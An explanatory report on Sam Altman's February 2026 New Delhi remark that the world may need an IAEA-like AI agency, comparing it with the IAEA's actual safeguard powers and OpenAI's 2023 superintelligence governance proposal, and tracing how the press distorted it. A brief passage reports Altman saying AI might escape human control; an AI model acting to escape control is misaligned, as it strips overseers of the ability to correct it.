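# Sam Altman's February 2026 call for an international AI agency like the IAEA

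## What are the IAEA, superintelligence and the AI summits?

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate artificial intelligence (AI) across borders, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported that he stressed the body's ability to act quickly.

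The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an organisation of governments with its headquarters in Vienna. It reports to the UN every year but has its own treaty, members and budget. News reports often call it the UN's nuclear watchdog, though its powers are narrower than that name suggests. Much of the argument over Altman's comparison is about what those powers are and where they come from.

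### What the IAEA does

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nuclear material in civilian use does not end up in weapons. Its statute, the treaty that set it up, includes both tasks. The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". To do this, it trains scientists, circulates technical information, writes safety standards and acts as a go-between when one member supplies another with materials or equipment. Its system of checks, called safeguards, consists of declarations, material accounting, monitoring and inspections. A state that accepts the agency's help with a project must also accept safeguards on that project.

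The IAEA had 180 member states at its annual conference in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). All of them sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. The Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. It began with 23 members and now has 35, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the long dispute over seats. The General Conference elects 22 of the 35 by region for two-year terms. The outgoing Board fills the other 13, and the statute requires it to choose the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Each governor has one vote, a simple majority decides most questions, and nobody has a veto.

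A Director General, currently Rafael Grossi of Argentina, runs the staff. The statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on the job.

According to a legal brief from the IAEA (2021), the statute authorises the agency to apply safeguards, but membership does not oblige a state to accept them. The right to inspect comes from a separate agreement between the agency and each state. Most states sign one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires it. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists three types of agreement, which open very different amounts of a country's nuclear industry to inspection.

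| Type of agreement | Which states sign it | What the agency may check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Facilities that the agency picks from a list the state offers |
| Item-specific | States outside the NPT (three in 2021) | Only the material and items that the agreement covers |

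The voluntary offers come from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT because they had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five decide which of their facilities go on the list, a choice that countries such as Japan and Brazil do not have.

In the early 1990s, undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light in two states even though both had comprehensive agreements. The Board responded in 1997 with a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives the agency the right to more information and wider access, from uranium mines to nuclear waste. The protocol is also voluntary, and in July 2021 it was in force in 131 of the 177 NPT states with comprehensive agreements.

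Nearly every state nonetheless has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. By the agency's figures, 191 states had one in force on 30 June 2025. That is more than the agency has members, because non-members can also sign. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards start with a declaration. The state reports what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors then compare the report with the plant's records and with what they find on site. The IAEA describes this as accountancy, with tamper-proof seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. (How much material inspectors must be able to notice missing, and how fast, is a technical matter with its own rules.)

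*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lays out the steps the statute prescribes when a state's accounts do not balance and the state cannot explain why. The inspectors report to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then decides whether the state is in non-compliance, the formal term for breaking its safeguards obligations. If it is, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board can take these last steps all at once or one after another.

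The IAEA acted slowly and in stages with Iran. Its inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and spent years trying to learn how they got there. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain the traces. Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council took another resolution, which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions.

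War broke out between the two votes, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the June 2025 finding. The United States soon joined in, and Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argues that there has been no non-compliance and that the attacks caused what the Board calls violations, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks may help explain why nobody has inspected the bombed plants, but they cannot explain the original finding, which came before the bombing and concerned the older uranium traces.

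The agency can do little more by itself. It cannot fine a state, impose trade sanctions or force its way into a site. Under the statute, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These measures hurt a state that depends on the agency's help much more than one that can enrich its own uranium.

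Real punishment is up to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The 2026 referral will probably not lead to new measures, since Russia and China have condemned it and can block them. The agency followed the same procedure both times, but the great powers no longer agreed in 2026.

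Inspection also depends on the state's cooperation, whatever the agreement requires. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they still could not establish what had happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. The agency estimated that this uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for about ten bombs.

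### Superintelligence and the other AI terms

Nuclear safeguards apply to materials with agreed definitions, such as enriched uranium, but people who use the same AI term often disagree about what it covers.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in New Delhi that AGI could arrive within five years, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* records, a listener could accept the forecast and still picture a different machine from the one Hassabis had in mind. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

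Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across all kinds of tasks, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. In 2023, OpenAI used the word for systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. An agency like the one Altman proposed might have nothing to inspect for years if it watched only for superintelligence, but it would have work much sooner if it started at AGI or below.

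A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is the trained system, a large set of numbers that a developer produces by running a learning procedure on enormous quantities of text, images or other data. As more capable models appear, older ones stop being frontier models even though they have not changed, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

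Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. One can count it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chips and time, and converting between the two is easy. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training run takes 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 operations, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

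A capability threshold is a level of ability above which special rules apply. A government might, for example, require extra security for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been built and tested, and the testers may miss things. Rule-makers therefore sometimes use training compute as a proxy for ability. If the compute threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the training run above would fall just short of it, and its developer could work that out before training began. Compute is a less accurate measure, however, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less of it.

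### The AI summits

Altman spoke at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of meetings between governments and AI companies. Britain held the first, a closed event about the risks of AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes it as a conversation about existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity's survival or its whole future.

The 2024 summit in Seoul still focused on safety, and AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. These come close to a capability threshold that the companies set and apply themselves. Each signatory promised to assess its models' risks, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. IAPS notes that several of the companies have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised.

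By the 2025 Paris summit, the organisers had put "action" in the title, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety". The New Delhi summit used the word "impact" instead. The Indian hosts built the programme around three sutras, or themes (People, Planet and Progress), and seven chakras, or working groups, and many panels dealt with adopting AI in finance, health care and farming. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants in the summit, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", but also found that safety and testing kept coming up in the discussions.

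Observers disagree about whether the change was good. IAPS sees the voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi as a retreat from those made in Seoul. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomed the turn to access and competition, and described the first summit's dominant worries as science fiction. A call for an international agency to coordinate powerful AI would have fitted the programme at Bletchley Park better than the one in New Delhi.

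India was the first country in the Global South to host a summit in the series. Brookings put attendance at about 300,000, and more than 100 countries sent delegates. The leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka joined India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation. Besides Altman and Hassabis, the company heads included Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, with a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris, perhaps partly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday.

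Accounts of the summit differ on whether it closed on 20 or 21 February because of a change to the public exhibition that ran alongside the talks. IndiaAI's official *Agenda* scheduled the exhibition for 16 to 20 February, but on 18 February the government added a day because of the crowds, as News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21 following overwhelming response* (2026) reported. On the 19th, the day of Altman's speech, the exhibition was open only to invited guests. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

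## What did Altman say in New Delhi?

Altman's slot on 19 February ran from 12:45 to 1 p.m., and he spoke for just under eight minutes. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) is one of two transcripts of the speech. The other has time stamps and accompanies a video on Dailymotion.

Digital Watch's transcript is the more garbled of the two. It includes the sentence "No AI lives in a world where we don't have to worry about safety", but Altman said that "no AI lab, no AI system" could deliver a good future alone. That wording appears in both Dailymotion's transcript and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The passage about the IAEA is almost intact. The transcripts differ there only in whether Altman said "change in circumstances" or "changing circumstances", and the Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by the *Independent on Saturday* has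 "changing".

### Superintelligence and three beliefs

Altman began by saying that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students, and that India was the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He added that in little more than a year, AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics to doing mathematical research.

About a minute in, Altman said OpenAI believed the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". If that was right, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and said OpenAI could be wrong, but the possibility deserved serious consideration.

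Altman's superintelligence forecast is about how capable a system is, while his 2028 forecast is about a total, which millions of copies of a merely competent model might reach. He gave no unit for "intellectual capacity", so it is hard to see how anyone could check the 2028 claim when the year ends. He was more concrete about superintelligence, saying that at some point in its development it would run a major company better than any executive ("certainly me") or do better research than the best scientists. "At some point" implies that an early version might not yet be able to do either.

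He then set out three beliefs that guide OpenAI's preparations. The first was democratization, by which he meant spreading access to AI, and power over it, widely. He called it "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralizing the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He claimed, without naming anyone, that some people would accept "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", a trade he thought wrong and unnecessary. Wide access also benefits OpenAI commercially. AFP reported that on the day of the speech the company announced a plan with Tata Consultancy Services to build data centre infrastructure in India.

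His second belief was in resilience, meaning defences across society in addition to making the models safe. He gave the example of biology, saying that very capable biological models will be available open source and that some could help people create new pathogens. OpenAI can train its own models to refuse such requests, but that doesn't affect models released by others. Altman therefore wanted a "society-wide approach" to defence, though he did not say what it would consist of.

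Finally, he believed that AI would not develop exactly as anyone predicted, so many people needed a stake in shaping the outcome. He listed problems that nobody yet knew how to think about: countries might fight new kinds of war with AI, they might need new social contracts, and a superintelligence might be aligned with a dictator. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals people intend for it, so if those goals were a dictator's, the result could be terrible even though the technical work had succeeded.

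Altman tied all three beliefs to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems so that society can use each one, get used to it and decide what to do next. He said this had worked "surprisingly well so far". At a press briefing the same day, he acknowledged that the strategy meant letting people do things with the technology that OpenAI might not like, according to Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power*, which carried a Press Trust of India report.

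Altman spent the longest part of the speech on the economy. He expected AI and robots to make many goods much cheaper, and said that government policy might be the only limit on how far costs could fall. He said AI would disrupt current jobs, since it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU" (the type of chip that runs most AI). But he argued that people care more about other people than about machines, and that they have always found new things to do. Many of today's jobs, he said, would look silly to people of 500 years ago. He did not predict what the new jobs would be.

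Altman closed by returning to the question of who should hold power. He said people needed agency as well as tools and wealth. In his view, the visions that AI companies offer come down to "either unilateral control or decentralized power", and he chose the second. He said sharing control meant accepting that some things would go wrong so that one thing did not go "mega-wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control.

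### The sentence about the IAEA

Altman mentioned the IAEA once, seven and a half minutes into the speech, in a sentence that took about twelve seconds. He had just argued for spreading control, and he added that he did not mean the world could do without regulation or safeguards (in the everyday sense, not the IAEA's). The world "obviously" needed them "urgently", he said, as it had for other powerful technologies. "In particular, we expect the world may need something like ...", he continued. He wanted such a body for the international coordination of AI and "especially" wanted it to be able "to rapidly respond to changing circumstances".

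Altman's wording was tentative. "Expect" makes the statement a forecast, "may" weakens the forecast, and "something like" leaves open how closely the new agency would resemble the IAEA. He did not offer to help set up the agency or ask the governments in the hall to do so.

Altman's remarks most naturally mean that some regulation is needed now and that an international body might also be needed, perhaps later. He used "urgently" in the previous sentence, about regulation and safeguards in general. For the agency he said "may need", which would be a strange choice of words if he thought it was urgent. A listener could still have thought "urgently" applied to the agency, because "in particular" presents it as one example of what the world needs.

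Altman named two functions, coordination and rapid response. Coordination could mean anything from governments comparing test results to governments jointly halting a dangerous project. Rapid response is nearly as broad, since "changing circumstances" could mean an accident, an attack or a sudden jump in what the models can do. The IAEA is also an odd model for rapid response. In the latest dispute with Iran, its Board found the country non-compliant in June 2025 but took almost fifteen months more to report it to the Security Council. Altman may have used the word "especially" because he wanted the new agency to be faster than the IAEA, but he did not explain how it would be.

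Altman said nothing in the speech about inspection, which the IAEA is best known for, or about whether outsiders would examine an AI company's models, data centres or records. He also did not mention a capability threshold, so his agency might cover the systems already on sale in February 2026 or only a future superintelligence. OpenAI's 2023 text, *Governance of superintelligence*, had discussed such a threshold, along with licences, audits and the tracking of compute, none of which appeared in the keynote.

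The IAEA's members are states, but private companies build most frontier models. Altman also did not say whether these companies would join the new agency, submit to it or only advise it. He did not explain what would happen to a government or company that ignored the agency. He gave no timetable, although he forecast that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away.

Altman also left out the IAEA's work promoting peaceful nuclear technology, which is half of its job. This is surprising given the rest of the speech, because an AI agency with a similar task could bring compute and expertise to poorer countries, which is close to what he means by democratization. The idea might also have been popular at this summit, the first in the series to be held in the Global South.

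The speech lasted only eight minutes, so OpenAI may have had views on the agency's powers that Altman left out. But the speech does not support the claim that he proposed an agency with particular powers.

### How the press reported it

AFP stayed close to Altman's words, reporting that an organisation "could be set up" to coordinate regulation and quoting his phrase "may need". Outlook India also printed the hedged sentence, but its headline said that Altman had called for a "Global AI Regulator". Within a day, Joshi (2026) had dropped the hedge. *OpenAI's Altman calls for global AI regulator at AI Impact Summit*, which condensed Outlook India's story for the news app Inshorts, said that, according to Altman, the world "needs" such an institution. Hersey (2026) also omitted the hedge in *Urgent need for AI regulation as global society is put to test*, an article for the regulatory news service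 MLex, writing that Altman expects the industry to need "a regulatory structure akin to" the IAEA.

"Regulator" is a stronger word than "coordination". A national regulator can usually make binding rules for companies and punish those that break them, whereas the IAEA cannot fine a state. The headline therefore described a body with more power than Altman had asked for, and more than the IAEA has.

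The least accurate account came from the Indian site TechStory. *The Global Governance of AGI and the Tipping Point of Superintelligence* (Esther, 2026) described a "formal proposal" for an agency that would carry out safety audits, monitor the deployment of highly capable models and have authority over frontier models. Neither transcript contains any of this. The article also quoted Altman as calling AI "a power technology with the potential to reshape the global order", but neither that sentence nor a quotation about India as a "laboratory" of frugal innovation is in either transcript. The phrase "power technology" may come from Outlook India, which had printed "power technologies" where Altman said "powerful technologies".

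Even the Digital Watch page with the full transcript contains an error. The session report above the transcript says Altman called for a body "to oversee AI safety", a task he never mentioned.

News reports also changed Altman's forecasts. *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) applied his 2028 date for intellectual capacity to superintelligence. The timing is similar, since he had put superintelligence a couple of years from February 2026, but the change turned a loose estimate into a deadline. CIOL's *100 million users, a 2-year AGI timeline* (2026) replaced superintelligence with AGI, a much less demanding threshold. The Tribune's *Altman backs PM Modi's democratisation of AI* softened his warning that centralization "could lead to ruin", reporting instead that it could be "a deeply undesirable future".

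### The Express Adda interview

On 20 February Anant Goenka of *The Indian Express* interviewed Altman for about an hour at Express Adda, the newspaper's event in New Delhi. Altman's answers were less polished than his keynote, and he sounded much more worried.

The best-known remark was an answer to a question about somebody else. Goenka had asked about the resignation of a safety chief at Anthropic. In the account by Vibe Code HQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog post, he replied that he agreed with one part of it, namely how things looked from inside the companies: "The world is not prepared." Extremely capable models were coming soon, he said. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* places what followed at about 39 minutes into the video. Altman expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and found that "stressful and anxiety-inducing". (A takeoff is the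 period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

His reason was that OpenAI's internal AI tools were already speeding up its research. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He said AGI now seemed "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". He also made clear that he had placed superintelligence, not AGI, a few years away, according to another blog, Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026).

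This is in tension with what he had said the day before about iterative deployment. That strategy works only if society has time to absorb one model before the next arrives, and a faster takeoff leaves less time. Altman did tell Goenka that change would come more slowly than people in the AI industry predict, because society has inertia. That inertia might protect some jobs for a while, but it also slows the governments and international bodies that would have to prepare for the new systems.

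When the conversation turned to China and cyberwarfare, Stellar Moments reports, Altman objected that more and more people were citing the dangers of AI "to justify a surveillance state" and giving little thought to the harm such a state would do. He had worried before that AI itself would give governments the means to watch everyone. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* describes him as "very afraid" of the surveillance state that AI would make possible.

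He said he felt "increasingly radicalized" about democratization and did not believe any other strategy would work. Asked for one piece of advice for Xi Jinping, Narendra Modi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, he said all four should put the technology in people's hands. Neither blog's account of the interview mentions an international agency. The closest remark in them is that the serious AI companies were willing to cooperate with each other on safety, which would not have to involve governments.

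### Democratization and a central agency

In the same speech, Altman warned against centralizing AI in "one company or country" and suggested a central body to coordinate it. Taken literally, the two do not conflict, because an agency of many governments is neither a company nor a country. The IAEA's Board has 35 members with one vote each, and the agency owns no country's nuclear industry. An AI body that helped governments share information and agree on a response to an emergency would leave the technology with whoever already had it.

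At the press briefing on 19 February, Altman said his study of history suggested it would be "disastrously bad" to concentrate AI power in one company or country, "even if it was in the name of safety". His reasons also apply to an international agency, whose supporters usually argue for it on safety grounds. An agency that could shut down data centres anywhere in the world would hold some of the concentrated power he warned against, even if many governments sat on its board.

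His complaint about surveillance raises the same difficulty, because nobody can verify an AI agreement without watching somebody. How serious this is depends on what the inspectors watch. Visits to the largest data centres would intrude on a few companies and governments, while checking what people run on their own computers would be much closer to the surveillance state he fears. His example of dangerous open-source biology models is a hard case, because an agency that tried to control them after release would have to look in very many places.

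The nuclear comparison has a further problem. The NPT exists to keep nuclear weapons in few hands, while Altman hopes to see powerful AI in as many hands as possible. The two aims could be compatible if there were a clear line between AI that everyone should have and AI that only a few, or nobody, should build. The agency would then spread the first kind and guard against the second. Altman did not draw such a line in New Delhi, so it is hard to tell which half of the IAEA's work he had in mind.

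Rapid response, the ability Altman "especially" wanted, is also the one that fits least well with spreading power around. Thirty-five governments that share control have to consult and vote, and some will want to delay. An agency that has to act within days would need its members to hand over authority in advance, probably to a small group or a single director.

Perhaps he would accept some central authority over the worst risks and leave everything else to a more open system. That would fit his argument that free societies should tolerate many small failures to avoid one enormous one. But the only enormous failure he named in that passage was totalitarian control. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen could also do irreparable harm, and wide access to AI makes one more likely. In the speech, Altman offered resilience as the answer to pathogens but did not say what should happen if it is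 not enough.

He has since discussed both dangers together. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that AI might escape human control, but that fear of this could lead to a few companies or people controlling the technology, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* reported. In September he described a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026). An agency could contribute to either problem if it were too weak to slow anyone down or strong enough to hold too much power itself.

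In New Delhi, Altman said that "we'll probably need superintelligence" to help design new governance mechanisms. He had just said that AI should extend each person's will, and the mechanisms were supposed to make that happen fairly and prevent problems such as very unequal access to compute. Hersey reported the remark more broadly, as one about AI governance in general. Altman did not say that the IAEA-like agency would have to wait for a superintelligence to design it.

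Even so, unequal access to compute would do much of its harm while companies were building the first superintelligence, before that system could give advice about the problem. The advice would also come from a machine owned by one company or government with an interest in the answer. Other countries would have to trust that the owner had not shaped the proposal to suit itself, and they would need a way to check.

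## How does the 2026 call compare with OpenAI's 2023 proposal?

OpenAI had called for an agency like the IAEA almost three years before the New Delhi speech, and its earlier proposal was much more specific. It published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023 under the names of three co-founders: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who was then chief scientist. The proposal is only about 800 words, and the three described it as their initial thinking.

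OpenAI's 2023 proposal opened by saying it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because such systems might threaten humanity's survival, it argued, the world "can't just be reactive" about them. It named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as other technologies that call for this kind of foresight.

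OpenAI's 2023 proposal called for coordination among the leading developers, an international authority over the most powerful projects, and research on how to make a superintelligence safe.

### The three parts of the plan

OpenAI's 2023 proposal suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. The major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would join, which would merge much of the industry. Alternatively, everyone could agree to limit how much the capability of the best models may grow each year, which would leave the companies separate and let them compete within that limit.

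A yearly limit needs a unit of capability, and the 2023 proposal did not include one. If the unit were a test score, a developer near the limit could train its model to do badly on the test. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman nevertheless returned to the idea of agreed limits, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The authority was the part of the proposal that resembled the IAEA. It would oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and regulate how they secured it. Security matters because anyone who steals a copy of a model can ignore the limits on its release. The authority would also lend its "backing power" to the yearly limit on capability,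 if the developers chose that form of coordination.

The IAEA has less power than the authority OpenAI proposed. It cannot order a state to run fewer reactors, whereas OpenAI's authority could have ordered a company not to release a model. The authority would also have covered "any effort" above the threshold, with no exception like the one nuclear safeguards make for the five nuclear-weapon states. Most of its work would therefore have been in the United States and China, two of the countries that those safeguards constrain least.

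To find the projects, the authority would track compute and energy use, which the authors thought "could go a long way" and gave "some hope" that the scheme was practicable. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip draws one kilowatt including its cooling. The data centre then needs 10 megawatts day and night, and 24 gigawatt-hours in all, so the local power company will know about it. (Knowing that a building uses a lot of electricity is still a long way from knowing what its owner is training there.)

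In 2023, OpenAI proposed building up to the international authority in stages. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of what the authority might one day require. Individual countries would then impose the requirements, and the authority would come last. The proposal did not explain how the world would get from national rules to an international body, which states would have to join, or what would happen to a state that refused. It also did not put a number on the threshold.

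OpenAI's 2023 proposal was clearer about what the authority should not regulate. The authority should concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI thought the risks of 2023's systems were on the scale of those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same rules to them would take attention away from superintelligence. The exemption would have covered ChatGPT as it then was, so the proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, though it would also have spared the company's smaller competitors.

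The 2023 proposal devoted two sentences to technical safety, which it called an open research question. OpenAI could work on this part without waiting for any government, and it started six weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team had four years to learn how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. The announcement also listed "new institutions for governance" among the things the world would need, but gave no details.

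### The argument against stopping

OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite its possible dangers. First, OpenAI expected it to lead to a much better world. Second, OpenAI thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone else from building it, because the benefits were so large, the cost fell every year, the number of developers was growing quickly and the field was already heading toward it. The proposal said that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

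The same facts are also a problem for the authority. If costs keep falling and more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, some of them will be able to do it where no inspector is looking. An authority that must find every project above the threshold could need much of the surveillance that OpenAI thought a ban would require.

One possible answer is that developers have less reason to hide from an inspector who will probably let them continue than from one who will shut them down. Most developers could then be counted on to come forward, and the authority would have to search for only a few. This is plausible for audits and safety tests, but less so for a yearly limit on capability, which bans everything above a certain level until the following year. A developer who wanted to get ahead would have as much reason to hide as under a permanent ban.

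### Reception in 2023

The idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA dates from at least 2021, before OpenAI's 2023 proposal. By April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, several people were asking for some kind of international body. Two AI experts, Marcus and Reuel, made the case in The Economist in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. In a passage that Marcus later quoted in Communications of the ACM, they called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, companies and academia. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, listed other calls from the same month. Google's Sundar Pichai said that AI would eventually need international treaties, and a Financial Times article suggested handing some research to an intergovernmental organisation to remove the profit motive. The latter suggestion is close to the joint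 government project that OpenAI mentioned in May.

OpenAI's version stood out because it came from a leading developer and covered few systems. Marcus recalls being surprised when Altman told him, just before they both testified to the US Senate that May, that he supported an international agency. But Marcus and Reuel were worried about bias, misinformation and cybercrime, which ordinary models can cause or worsen. OpenAI's proposed authority would have addressed these problems only when they involved a system above the threshold.

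The narrower scope did avoid one objection. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a reply to Marcus and Reuel, warned of an invasive government that could monitor how people used AI and punish them for unapproved uses. OpenAI had explicitly kept its proposed authority out of decisions about what an AI may say.

Some press coverage made the proposal's forecast sound more certain than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that AI would outperform experts in most fields within a decade, omitting the proposal's qualifier "conceivable", though it did note that the proposal barely defined superintelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) took the forecast to mean that the world had ten years to prepare. It also noted that OpenAI's official blog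 had not used the word "superintelligence" between 2015 and 2022.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded at a press conference on 12 June 2023, after Altman had met the UN's senior managers. The United Nations' transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, quotes him as "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA because it was solid, was based on knowledge and had "some regulatory functions", "even if limited". When a reporter asked him to describe the new agency, he replied that only member states could create it. He also said that AI developers were the first to say regulation was needed, but that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

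Guterres also had doubts about fixed rules. He said AI moved so fast that norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow, and in many areas he preferred codes of conduct that governments, companies and scientists could keep revising. A threshold written into a treaty would be difficult to keep up to date, since every change could require a new negotiation. The states could avoid that by letting the agency change the threshold itself, but this would give the agency more power.

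UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised to appoint an advisory body on AI, which produced its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The report made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, but not an agency with inspectors. It discussed an international AI agency only in its reflections on possible institutions, under a heading phrased as a question.

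Specialists in nuclear policy were mostly unconvinced by OpenAI's proposal. In a direct reply, *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states built the nuclear system because they agreed that the danger was real and what it was, whereas nobody had yet shown a credible way that AI could destroy the world. Digital Watch's summary of his article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, adds that private companies dominate AI and that AI, being intangible, is hard to safeguard in the way inspectors safeguard uranium.

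Afina and Lewis (2023) made a similar case in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British think tank. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave traces inspectors can detect, while AI is mostly software, which people can copy. Afina and Lewis suggested that countries oversee AI products somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. They preferred an international body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but does not inspect anyone.

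Afina and Lewis's disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it seems. OpenAI's proposal also included audits and limits on release, and national regulation was one of its stages. Afina and Lewis differed mainly in wanting the rules to cover ordinary AI products and in not giving the international body enforcement powers. Their point about copying is strongest for models already in circulation. OpenAI's authority would have been most concerned with models still in training, and Afina and Lewis accept that training can require supercomputers with enormous processing power.

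Critics also pointed to the IAEA's own record. Quartz wrote that its mixed success in controlling the spread of nuclear technology offered little reassurance about an AI agency, and a commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. Support for parts of the proposal still grew. Marcus recounts that later in 2023 a group including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed auditing, licensing and international governance.

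### What had changed by February 2026

The table sets the 2023 proposal beside the New Delhi speech as transcribed by Digital Watch.

| | May 2023 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute | None given |
| Powers | Inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security levels | Coordinate internationally and respond rapidly; no specific powers |
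| Scope | Superintelligence efforts above the threshold; not smaller models or what an AI may say | "AI", with no limits given |
| Path to creation | Voluntary steps by companies, then national rules, then an international authority | None given |
| Purpose | To reduce existential risk | Coordination; no particular danger named |
| Expected date of superintelligence | "Conceivable" within ten years (by 2033), for AI that exceeds experts in most domains | Perhaps "only a couple of years" (about 2028), for "early versions" |

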